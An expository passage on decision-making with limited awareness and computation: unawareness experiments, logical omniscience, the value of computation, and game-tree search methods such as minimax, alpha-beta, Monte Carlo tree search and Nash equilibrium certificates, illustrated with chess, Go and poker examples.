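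But the players did not behave as the theory predicts. Of the 66 sellers who could have kept the buyer unaware, 46 mentioned the feature anyway. Only 19 of the 66 buyers bought one unit, the best quantity, compared with 45 of 71 when both players had been told about the feature. So at least 27 of the 46 buyers who heard about it from the seller chose badly. Li and Schipper conclude that the news confused them. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that unawareness reduces unravelling, but not the explanation that sellers exploit buyers' unawareness by staying silent.

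Some sellers may not have realised that the buyer was unaware. Interviews after the first sessions in Xi'an suggested that sellers had overlooked this in the instructions, so the researchers spaced out the text and added a reminder of the rules for messages. The share of sellers who mentioned the feature then fell from 11 of 13 to 20 of 32. More practice might bring behaviour closer to the theory, but it is hard to test this by repeating the game, because a buyer who has learned of the feature is no longer unaware of it.

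### Getting people to share what they have thought of

The incentive to speak up also depends on what the other person has overlooked. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) consider a buyer who offers a contractor a choice of contracts without having thought of every possible level of his costs. If she has overlooked only high costs, a contractor with such costs will tell her about them, because otherwise she will not offer him a contract worth taking. A contractor with lower costs may tell her too, since he looks better by comparison. If she has overlooked only low costs, knowing about them would save her money, but no contractor mentions them, because doing so would make his own costs look worse or reveal that he could accept less.

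*Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) proposes a procedure that encourages people to share what they have thought of. Suppose a project involves three items, but each of two contractors has thought of only two. One estimates costs of 23 for item *a* and 41 for item *b*, or 64 in total. The other estimates 38 for *b* and 29 for *c*, or 67 in total. The first contractor's bid is lower, but the two bids cover different items.

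A mediator tells both contractors about all three items and asks them to complete their estimates without changing the figures they have already given. The first adds 16 for *c*, for a total of 80. If the second adds, say, 10 for *a*, its total is 77, so it is now cheaper. The mediator repeats the process until nobody has anything to add. Pram and Schipper prove that suitable payments, based on those in a second-price auction, make it optimal for each contractor to report honestly whatever the other does. The result is efficient given everything the participants have thought of between them, but the project may still need a fourth item that nobody has thought of.

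## Knowing the rules without seeing their consequences

A chess player considering a queen sacrifice knows the move but has not worked out where it leads. Her problem differs from that of a contractor who has never thought of an item and so cannot price it. The rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw under best play, so in principle she has had all the information she needs since she learned them.

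### Logical omniscience

Someone is *logically omniscient* if they know everything that follows from what they know. Expected utility theory assumes that agents are logically omniscient. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, traces this assumption to the theory's states, which are consistent descriptions of how the world might be. In one of his examples, an agent can have $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, the box contains $200 in every state, because no consistent description includes a wrong digit of √2. The theory therefore treats the box the same as $200 in cash and counts an agent who takes the $100 as irrational, although hardly anyone knows the digit.

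Likewise, if the queen sacrifice wins, it wins in every consistent state, so the theory requires the player to be certain of this before she starts thinking, which leaves her nothing to discover. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out that a chess program could eventually find the move the theory recommends but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Real chess players do gain from thinking. A player would be rash to give up her queen before calculating anything. If she then thinks for ten minutes and finds that the sacrifice forces checkmate, she should make it, even though the board has not changed and nobody has told her anything.

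### Probabilities that change through calculation

The statistician I. J. Good used the term *dynamic probabilities* for estimates of this kind, which can change as a person calculates, even without new evidence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that they cannot obey the standard axioms of probability, which give logically equivalent claims the same probability. Suppose the player thinks the sacrifice has a 0.25 chance of winning. The axioms allow only 0 or 1, because the rules already determine the answer.

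Conditioning also cannot explain how her estimate changes. She learns a logical truth by calculating. Under the probability axioms, that truth already had probability 1, and conditioning on something with probability 1 changes nothing.

A bookmaker who had calculated further than she had could sell her bets on the sacrifice and be sure of a profit. His profit would show that he knows more, not that her estimate was unreasonable. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues later designed algorithms called *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them over time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* observes that their theory does not usefully estimate how much computation a given task will need.

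### Impossible worlds

Another remedy is to let some states be inconsistent, such as one in which the digit of √2 is 1. Philosophers call these *impossible worlds*. Lipman sees three problems with simply adding them all to the table:

- To cover bets on any of the first 10,000 digits, the table would need at least 100,000 states. The agent would have to rank every way of assigning payoffs to them, which is a strange demand to make of someone who has trouble calculating.
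- Some states would be bizarre. In one of them, 200 times 1 would not be 200.
- Savage's theory relies on what an agent would prefer after learning that some event had occurred. Nobody has sensible preferences after learning that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

Savage himself suspected in 1967 that dropping logical omniscience would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

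Lipman instead works backwards from the agent's choices. If the agent takes the $100, he must think the box might be empty, so the model includes a world in which it is. More generally, if two logically equivalent pieces of information lead the agent to different choices, the model adds a world in which one is true and the other is not. Under fairly weak conditions, the agent chooses as if he were maximising expected utility over the possible and impossible worlds together. He does not have to think about the impossible worlds, which are part of the theorist's description of his choices.

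One of these conditions excludes most chess players. It requires that if the agent learns from A everything he would learn from B, and from B everything he would learn from C, then he learns from A everything he would learn from C. A player who can see three moves ahead may violate this. She sees that she can reach a second position, where she would see a forced checkmate, but she cannot see the checkmate from her current position. Lipman acknowledges that the theory rules out agents with a fixed amount of time for reasoning. It also rules out anyone who learns more from two clues together than from each separately.

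### Measuring unawareness in time

*A Computational Theory of Awareness and Decision Making* (Devanur and Fortnow, 2009) measures how unaware a person is of an object by how long she would need to generate it in her environment. Fortnow's *Bounding Rationality by Computation Complexity* gives the example of restaurants, most of which take some effort to bring to mind. On this view, an advertisement can change where someone eats without telling her anything about the food, because it reduces the time she needs to think of the restaurant.

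People generate ideas in different ways, so Devanur and Fortnow also offer a definition that does not depend on any particular method. It uses a procedure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which runs every possible program at once and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If a 10-bit program produces an object in 1,000 steps, the object appears after about a million steps in total.

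A chess player can generate any legal move in a moment but may need years to prove that it wins. The measure captures this difference well. It is less informative about what she believes, because she can say "the sacrifice wins" in a second without any idea whether it is true.

### Acts as programs

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts from the way people describe their options. In this theory, an act is a short program that combines simple acts with yes-or-no tests, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google". If the agent's ranking of programs meets certain consistency conditions, the theorist can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that fit the ranking.

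Two programs can have the same effect without the agent noticing. In a 1982 experiment that Blume and colleagues discuss, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers described how many patients out of 100 would live, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent when they gave the equivalent number of deaths. In the model, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate tests, which the agent connects only if they are equivalent in her own theory of the world.

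The basic model still requires the decision maker to be indifferent between any two programs that her theory makes equivalent, however hard the equivalence is to work out. If her theory includes the rules of chess, she has to know all their consequences. To avoid this, Blume and colleagues also consider impossible worlds, in which a test and its opposite can both be true.

In this model, the decision maker need not compare every pair of programs, for example because doing so would take too much computation or because her list of choices is incomplete. When her preferences are partial, each state can specify both which tests are true and which completion of her ranking applies, as if she were uncertain about her own preferences.

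The chess player would like to follow the program "if the sacrifice wins, play it; otherwise castle". This program is at least as good as either move alone, but she cannot follow it until she can work out whether the sacrifice wins.

### The value of a computation

Good distinguished *type I* rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from *type II* rationality, which takes them into account. Russell and Wefald apply type II rationality to each step of a calculation in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. The *value of a computation* is how much the agent expects it to improve her final choice, minus what she loses by spending time on it.

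Suppose castling gives the player a 0.6 chance of winning. The sacrifice wins only if two defences both fail, and she thinks each has an independent 0.5 chance of working, so the sacrifice has a 0.25 chance of winning. Checking a defence takes time, which reduces her chance of winning by 0.02.

| Plan | Chance of winning before time costs | Average cost of time | Net chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice immediately | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
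| Castle immediately | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Check one defence, then choose | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Check one defence and, if it fails, the other | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Under the last plan, she finds a winning sacrifice a quarter of the time and otherwise castles, so her chance of winning is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. She needs the second check only half the time, so the average penalty for checking is 0.03. Her net gain from calculating is 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.07. If castling had a 0.95 chance of winning, calculating would add only 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, less than the 0.03 penalty, and she should castle immediately.

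### Why judging one step at a time stops too early

Russell and Wefald used the *single-step assumption*, which values each computation as if it were the last. Under this assumption, the player in the example would not check any defences. If she checks one and it fails, the sacrifice's chance of winning rises to 0.5, which is still worse than castling. The first check cannot change her move, so by itself it only loses her 0.02. But if that defence fails, the second check becomes worthwhile, because it would raise her chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 on average.

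*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved that whenever the single-step rule recommends more thinking, the best policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. The agent should stop if the rule recommends stopping now and would still recommend it after anything she might find by continuing. The chess example doesn't meet this condition, because the rule would recommend continuing once the first defence had failed.

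They also proved that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the expected gain from perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. For the chess player, this is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. In a single case, however, a rational agent can lose more utility to computation than the decision is worth. Suppose one move is known to win half the time, while another wins either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The player simulates games with the second move, and each simulation loses her so little utility that she should stop only when wins and losses differ by two. Each pair of simulations has a 4 in 9 chance of cancelling out. Her beliefs are then the same as before the pair, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is.

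Hay and colleagues show that computations cannot generally be ranked by something like Weitzman's reservation values, because the best one to do first can depend on the value of another option. Suppose one move is worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and each value is equally likely. A third move has a known value. Examining either of the first two reduces the payoff by 0.2. If the third move is worth 0, the agent should examine the first move first, for an expected value of 1.05 instead of 1.01. If it is worth 1, she should start with the second, for 1.20 instead of 1.14. Weitzman's rule assumes that Pandora must open a box before she can keep its prize, but a chess player can make a move she has not examined.

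An agent also shouldn't simply choose the computation that gives her the most information. Tuisov (2026) proved in *Search as Computation Allocation* that this can capture an arbitrarily small share of the available benefit. For example, a computation might settle which of two moves is better, but this hardly helps if the moves are almost equal. Tuisov also notes that working out the ideal series of computations is generally as hard as the original problem, which brings back the regress of deciding how to decide.

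Approximations can still be useful. Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption "untenable in general", but their program for the board game Othello used it to beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions.

### Learning which estimates to trust

The player also needs probabilities for the results of her calculations, and she cannot derive these from the rules without doing the calculations. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent who learns from experience which estimates to trust. They start with a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under Bayesian theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. If she cannot predict it better than chance, she should presumably take the 0.6.

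Their agent faces a long series of decisions and draws on a collection of *hypotheses*. Each hypothesis is a procedure that recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. Before every decision, the agent holds an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its funds if it cannot afford that much.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder, and uses the bid as her estimate of the reward.
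3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Hypotheses also receive small allowances.

Suppose one hypothesis always bets on a digit of π and promises 0.9, while another always takes the sure payment and promises 0.6. The bet pays only 0.5 on average, so the first hypothesis loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins and pays the full 0.9. It soon runs out of money, while the second breaks even and takes control.

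The allowances ensure that failed hypotheses get further chances. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list receives 1/*n* in round *n*. If it has no money at round 1,000, it can bid 0.6 again by about round 1,820. If it has none at round 1,000,000, it can't bid 0.6 again until about round 1,820,000. Tests become rarer but never stop, because the allowances for each hypothesis sum to infinity. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which prevents the agent from overestimating her rewards on average in the long run.

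Oesterheld and colleagues call such an agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent*. She does not overestimate her rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis promises more than she expects, she keeps rejecting it only if it has repeatedly failed her tests. They prove that if she can easily identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount, she will eventually average at least that much. She also learns to bet on digits of π when the sure payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is above 0.5. To do this, she needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses she tests.

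The theory also covers a case in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. An agent can take a reward of 0.5, or an option that pays 1 if her own program would take the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If she knew which she would choose, she would know the other was better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because the other option pays nothing whenever she chooses it.

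This theory does not help a chess player with a single difficult move. Its guarantees concern long-run averages, so an agent can make any finite number of bad choices and still satisfy them. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limit, and say that people could not in practice use any theory to work out what odds to offer on an unproved conjecture. Their agent also considers only the reward from the current decision, so the theory suits a series of separate chess puzzles better than the moves of one game. It could explain how someone who has solved thousands of puzzles comes to trust some rules of thumb over others.

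### Is failing to compute a kind of unawareness?

If an agent is aware only of what she can take into account without further reflection, a player who has not found a forced win is unaware of it. Her decision goes wrong in much the same way as that of the tenant who forgot that landlords sell apartments. The two cases are also alike under Devanur and Fortnow's measure, because each person needs time to generate what she is missing.

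But unlike the tenant, who had no view about a sale, the player can ask whether the sacrifice wins, give it a probability of 0.25, and estimate the value of finding out. She does not need a catch-all for this. She could also work out the answer from the rules, while the farmer with the deformed barley could not have deduced that there was a fungus.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the person is unaware of. The player is aware of the sacrifice and of the claim that it wins, but may be unaware of the quiet fourth move that makes it work. Her awareness grows when she thinks of that move, but not when she then calculates that the sacrifice wins, because she had already asked whether it did.

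The difference affects which old preferences someone should keep. An extension keeps every earlier comparison, which makes sense when the tenant hears of another apartment and learns nothing about the others. But if the chess player preferred castling to the sacrifice and then discovers that the sacrifice wins, she should reverse that preference. She should keep her preference for winning over losing. Calculation can therefore extend her preferences over results to moves, but it may also overturn her earlier ranking of the moves.

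Failing to see what the rules imply also affects how much consistency we can require of a player. Suppose she prefers one sequence of moves to another without noticing that both lead to the same position. If she cares only about the result, her preferences can't be completed coherently without dropping this one, so they fail Bradley's test of coherent extendability. Requiring her to pass would again mean requiring logical omniscience. A more realistic test would use only the equivalences she recognises, as Lipman's model does, but she could then pass with preferences she would abandon after a little more thought.

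When an agent cannot compare two options, what she should do next depends partly on why. If she has not finished calculating, more thought may settle the matter, and she can weigh its expected benefit against the time and effort it would take. But if she is torn between a quiet apartment and a convenient one, she may already know everything relevant about both, and further calculation may not favour either.

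## Searching game trees too large to survey

With enough calculation, a chess player could always work out which of two moves is better. Chess involves no chance and hides nothing from either player. Hamkins (2025) states in *The fundamental theorem of finite games* that in every finite two-player game of this kind, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which is true of chess, because the full calculation is too long to finish.

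### Working backwards from the end

The direct way to find the best move is *backward induction*. It starts with the results of finished games. Each position one move from the end is then assigned the result that the player to move would choose, and the process repeats back to the opening. When one player's gain is the other's loss, this is called *minimax*, because one player always picks the highest value available and the other the lowest. The method works because both players always know where they are in the tree, which is not true in poker.

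Backward induction has to cover every position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) counts 5,478 legal positions in noughts and crosses, but around 10⁴⁷ in chess and 10¹⁷⁰ in Go. A computer that evaluated a billion chess positions a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years to cover them all. There are more possible games than positions, because players can reach the same position by different routes. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ games of chess, assuming 40 pairs of moves with 1,000 possibilities for each pair.

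Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that any method for finding perfect play in generalised chess, on an *n* by *n* board, takes time that grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case. The ordinary board has a fixed size, so the theorem does not rule out a shortcut for it, but nobody has found one. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate only through positions with seven pieces or fewer.

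### Alpha-beta search

A player who only wants the best move from one position can skip much of the tree. In this example from Plaat, she has three moves and her opponent has three replies to each. The numbers are her payoffs.

| Her move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Her opponent will choose the lowest payoff in each row, so her best move is B, which guarantees her 2. Minimax examines all nine payoffs to find this, but *alpha-beta search* examines only seven:

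1. It examines the whole first row and finds that A guarantees her 1.
2. It examines the whole second row and finds that B guarantees her 2.
3. It finds that the first reply to C gives her 1. Since C cannot be worth more than that, it is worse than B, and the other replies to C do not matter.

In deeper trees, the search also skips moves of hers that her opponent would never give her the chance to play.

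The saving depends on the order in which the search examines moves. If it starts with B and looks at the opponent's best replies first, it needs only five payoffs. The three payoffs in row B prove that she can get at least 2, and the lowest payoff in each row proves that she cannot get more. The lowest payoff in row B is used in both proofs.

The same reasoning applies to longer games. A proof that she can get at least a certain value needs one good move at each of her turns, but every reply by her opponent. A proof that she cannot get more needs every move of hers, but only one good reply to each. Each proof therefore branches only at every other turn. If there are *w* moves at each turn and the depth *d* is even, the two proofs together need

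2 × *w*^(*d*/2) − 1

of the tree's leaves, the positions where it ends. This is about twice the square root of the total. With 30 moves and a depth of 8, it comes to about 1.6 million leaves instead of 656 billion. No method can prove the value with fewer.

A program can therefore search up to twice as deep in the same time. This best case requires examining the best move first, before the search has established which move is best. Programs solve this problem by searching one move deep, then two, then three, and using each result to order the moves for the next search. According to Plaat, strong programs try the best move first in more than 90 per cent of positions. A bad order slows the search but does not change its answer.

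### Solved games

*Weakly solving* a game means finding strategies that achieve the result of best play from the starting position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did this for checkers in 2007, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) did it for Othello. Chess and full-size Go remain unsolved, but *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) solved Go on many small boards under a rule that forbids recreating any earlier position.

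| Game | Result of best play | Possible positions | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Draw | 5 × 10²⁰ | About 10¹⁴ calculations |
| Othello | Draw | 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions |
| Go on a 5×5 board | Black wins all 25 points | Under 10¹² | 2 × 10⁹ steps |
| Go on a 5×6 board | Black wins by 4 points | Under 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹² steps |

Takizawa's search covered roughly one Othello position in seven billion. He used an existing program's estimates to decide what to prove. From nearly three million positions ten moves into the game, he selected 2,587 and guessed the value of each. If all the guesses were right, the game had to be a draw. He then solved about 1.5 billion later positions, which confirmed every guess, so the proof does not depend on the program's estimates. Much of the work went into positions where one player seemed far ahead, because those results still had to be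 proved.

Takizawa's program never loses, but it may only draw even if its opponent blunders. Finding the best move after every mistake an opponent could make takes much more work. For Othello on a 6×6 board, this meant examining 43 billion positions in *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), compared with 1.3 billion for a weak solution.

Kharma and Schintke found that the effort for Go grows about tenfold with every two or three points added to the board. They estimate that a 6×6 board would take at least 10¹⁴ steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines. The full board has 361 points, so at that rate it would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as long.

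Discarding moves that look useless can be a mistake. An *eye* in Go is an empty point that helps to protect the stones around it, and players almost never fill their own. On a 1×12 board, a search that skipped moves that did so could not prove that Black wins by two. To win by that much, Black has to fill an eye and let White capture three stones, which changes the positions that players may legally create later.

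Mathematicians can prove that the first player has a winning strategy in the board game Hex without examining any positions. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) credits the proof to John Nash. Hex cannot end in a draw, so if the first player had no winning strategy, the second player would have one. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy herself, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then have winning strategies, which is impossible. The proof works for every finite board, but it does not show what the winning strategy is.

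### Estimating positions

In larger games, a program usually has to stop partway down the tree and estimate the value of the positions it has reached. A typical *evaluation function* for chess adds up weighted scores for features such as material, mobility and king safety. The resulting ranking of positions is provisional, because a deeper search can reverse it, for example by finding that a move that wins a rook also allows checkmate.

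Stopping at a fixed depth can also cause a program to postpone a loss instead of avoiding it. Suppose a program looks four moves ahead and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop on the fourth. If it sacrifices a pawn first, the opponent has to spend a move capturing it, and the bishop falls on the sixth move instead. The search stops before then, so the program seems to lose only the pawn. It plays the sacrifice and eventually loses both pieces. This is called the *horizon effect*. Programmers reduce it by continuing the search in unsettled positions until no captures or immediate threats remain, but a loss can still lie beyond the point where the search stops.

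Looking deeper can make choices worse on average. Suppose a player has one winning move and one losing move, and her opponent has ten replies to each. All ten replies to the winning move leave her winning. One reply to the losing move beats her, and the other nine leave her winning. She labels positions "won" or "lost", and each label has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If she labels the two positions her own moves lead to, and tosses a coin when the labels match, she picks the winning move 90 per cent of the time.

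If she looks one move further, she judges a move to be winning only if she labels the position after each of the ten replies as "won". The probability of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for the winning move, and 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.04, for the losing one. She usually judges both moves to be losing and has to choose between them at random, so her success rate falls to 65 per cent.

Researchers discovered in the 1980s that searching deeper can lead to worse decisions in some artificial games, a problem called *lookahead pathology*. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes later work by Dana Nau and colleagues, who found that the problem is worst when there are many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function uses few distinct values. In chess, nearby positions tend to have similar values, so deeper search usually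 helps, though Nau's team found the problem in some parts of the game.

### Players with limited foresight

*Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) gives a formal model of players who look only part of the way through the game tree. In its chess example, Black has a king and a pawn against White's king and two pawns. Black looks two moves ahead and judges positions mainly by material, so he advances his pawn to get a queen. White brings up his king, which leaves Black with no legal move except to promote the pawn. White then checkmates him with a pawn.

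In Grossi and Turrini's model, a *sight function* specifies which continuations a player can see from each position. A prioritized list of criteria, such as checkmate, then a draw, then extra material, ranks all positions, whether or not the game is over. The player applies backward induction to the part of the tree she can see, makes a move, and repeats the process with a new view on her next turn. They prove that games of this kind have an equilibrium.

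They also show that these games are a special case of Halpern and Rêgo's games with unawareness. Players in the earlier models could miss some branches but always saw at least some ways the game might end, whereas a short-sighted player may not see any. The model does not explain what determines how far she sees. She also predicts her opponent's replies from her own view of the tree, so the model does not suit a player who suspects that her opponent sees further.

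### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search worked well for chess but poorly for Go, where a player typically has about 250 moves. In 2006 Go programmers started using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which spends more time on moves that have done well so far. It builds its tree by repeating three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves until it reaches a position outside the tree.
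2. It estimates the value of that position, for example by playing random moves until the game ends.
3. It adds the position to the tree and includes the estimate in the average for every position along the path.

The most popular version, UCT, follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*).

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and the constant *c* controls how much the search explores. Calculating this score is much faster than estimating the value of each computation. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. One move has averaged 0.6 over 80 tries and another 0.5 over 20. They score 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the second move next. If it had tried each move 50 times with the same averages, it would choose the first. A move's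 score rises while the search tries other moves, so the search always returns to it eventually. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best move in the limit. But Nguyen and Ramanujan note that, in the worst case, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the tree's depth. UCT also tends to misjudge positions in which the opponent has a short forced win, because many harmless replies can outweigh one strong reply in the average.

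Averages can also hide the difference between a good move and a bad one. Suppose players always have two moves, and only one of them wins when a win is possible. The table shows the percentage of positions that are winning for the first player after her good move and after her bad one, counting all positions equally.

| Moves from the start | After the good move | After the bad move |
|---|---|---|
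| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 6 | 68.8 | 65.6 |

Nguyen and Ramanujan use this convergence to prove that UCT can choose worse moves when it searches more, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Their theorem needs a very large *c*, at least about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, which makes the search divide its time almost evenly among the moves. In practice, programs concentrate on the better moves, which keeps the averages further apart. Even so, the artificial games resemble chess in one respect. In 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90 per cent of the alternatives to the best move changed the expected winner.

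### Progressive widening

UCT normally tries every legal move in a position once before it repeats any, which takes too long when there are hundreds. With *progressive widening*, which Rémi Coulom introduced for Go in 2007, the search starts with a few moves and adds more as it returns to the position. One common rule allows √*n* moves after *n* visits, so the search considers 10 moves after 100 visits and needs about 62,000 visits to consider all 250 moves in a typical Go position.

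A program using this rule admits new moves on a fixed schedule, however good the existing ones are. Unlike a reservation value, the schedule requires no probabilities, only an order in which to admit the moves. The program eventually admits every legal move, so UCT should still find the best one in the limit. But a search that stops after 10,000 visits never tries the 150 moves at the bottom of the list.

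### Sampling chance events

Sampling can offer a stronger guarantee when a player faces chance instead of an opponent. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) consider an agent with a simulator of her decision problem. For each of her *k* actions, she simulates *C* possible next states. She does the same from each of those states, down to a depth of *H*, and then works backwards to find the action with the highest estimated value. The tree has (*kC*)^*H* leaves, so two actions, three samples and a depth of five give 6⁵ = 7,776 leaves.

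Kearns and colleagues proved that she can get as close as she likes to the best expected reward by making *C* and *H* large enough. The values she needs do not depend on the number of states, which can even be infinite. She only has to estimate the average value of what comes next, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the sample size. Similarly, a pollster does not need a larger sample for a larger country.

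The time she needs still grows exponentially with *H*, which Kearns and colleagues show is unavoidable without further assumptions. Suppose she has two actions, values a reward nine tenths as much for each step it is delayed, and will accept a loss of 10 per cent of the highest possible total. The theorem's formulas then give a depth of 79 and more than 10⁸⁷⁰ leaves, far more than the number of possible chess games. Nobody could run the algorithm at that size, but the result proves that planning can be possible even with a huge number of states.

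The argument also does not apply to an opponent's moves. Leaving out one dice roll in a thousand barely affects an average, but a player who overlooks one reply in thirty may overlook the one that checkmates her.

### How engines combine these methods

The strongest programs rely on estimates for most of their decisions, so they cannot guarantee perfect play. The chess program Stockfish uses alpha-beta search with a small neural network as its evaluation function. It skips or shortens the search of moves that look unpromising, so it can miss something that a full search to the same depth would find. When few enough chess pieces remain, programs can look up the correct result in tables made by backward induction.

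AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. The Go program KataGo and the chess program Leela Chess Zero work similarly. The network gives each move a probability, which multiplies the exploration term in the selection formula. Like progressive widening, this directs the search to a few moves first, and a good move with a very low probability may hardly be searched.

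A program can play better than any human and still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, a Go program. Human amateurs could beat this new program, yet it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo.

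## Proving a strategy good without exploring the whole game

To rule out weaknesses like KataGo's, a player needs a proven limit on how much her strategy can lose against any opponent. Calculating the opponent's best reply gives that limit, but normally requires the whole game tree. Zhang and Sandholm (2020) showed in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* that part of the tree can be enough. Their method also covers games with hidden information, where searching part of a tree is harder than in chess.

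### Why hidden information makes partial search harder

A chess player can evaluate a position without knowing how the game reached it, but this does not work in the following card game. Ann and Bob each put $1 in a pot, and Ann draws an ace or a queen with equal probability. Bob cannot see her card. Ann can fold and lose her dollar, or bet another dollar. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose $1, or call. If he calls, Ann wins $2 with the ace and loses $2 with the queen.

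Ann should always bet with the ace. If she also bluffs with a fraction *b* of her queens, then the probability that she has the queen after a bet is *b*/(1 + *b*), and calling gives Bob an average of 2(*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*) dollars. This is better than losing $1 by folding only if *b* is more than one third. The value of Bob's position therefore depends on what he believes about Ann's card, which depends on how she would play each card, including the one she doesn't have.

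In equilibrium, Ann bluffs with one queen in three and Bob calls two bets in three. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much it can lose, relative to equilibrium play, against the best reply to it.

| How often Ann bluffs with a queen | Bob's best reply | Ann's average result | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | $0 | $0.33 |
| One time in three | Calling and folding are equally good | $0.33 | $0 |
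| Always | Always call | $0 | $0.33 |

Suppose Bob waits until Ann bets, assumes that she bluffs one time in three, and calculates what to do next. Calling and folding both lose him $1 on average, so he may settle on always folding. Ann could then bet every hand and win $1 each time. Bob's calculation was correct for the part of the tree he examined, but it left out how his strategy would affect Ann's decision to bet.

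### Bounds in place of payoffs

Zhang and Sandholm start with a *pseudogame*, a partly explored game in which only upper and lower bounds on the payoffs are known for unexplored branches. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both choose at random and average zero. Suppose Ann also has a third move, which starts a long new game instead. Nobody has explored that game, but its rules guarantee her a payoff between −3 and 0.5.

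Suppose both players still choose heads or tails at random. To check these strategies, we calculate the most each player could gain by changing only their own strategy, assuming every unexplored branch turns out as well for them as its bounds allow. Ann could get at most 0.5 from the third move, compared with the 0 she gets now. Bob cannot gain, because Ann never starts the unexplored game and he cannot reach it himself. The strategies are therefore within 0.5 of equilibrium.

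In general, the check compares two numbers for each player:

- the most she could get by changing her own strategy, with unexplored branches at their upper bounds;
- what her present strategy gives her, with unexplored branches at their lower bounds.

If the first exceeds the second by at most ε for every player, the pseudogame and the strategies together form an *ε-certificate*.

Exploring one more step can improve the certificate. Suppose Bob has 100 replies to Ann's third move, and one of them ends the game with a loss of 1 for Ann. If he plans to use that reply, the third move is worth −1 to her. Neither player can now gain by deviating, so the certificate is exact, although the other 99 replies remain unexplored.

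The result holds in the full game because the true payoffs lie within the bounds. A player who deviates gets at most the upper bound on her payoff from deviating, and her present strategy gives her at least its lower bound. The gap between these two bounds is at most ε, so she can gain at most ε by deviating, however the players would act in the unexplored branches. Checking a certificate takes time proportional to its size, even if the full game is infinite.

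### Finding a certificate

The check works for any number of players, but Zhang and Sandholm give a method for finding certificates only in two-player zero-sum games. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve the pseudogame twice, once with every unexplored branch at its best for Ann and once with every branch at its worst for her.
2. Take Ann's strategy from the version that is worse for her and Bob's from the version that is worse for him. The difference between the values of the two versions is the smallest gap the current pseudogame can guarantee.
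3. If the gap is too large, explore the branches that the players would reach if both were optimistic.

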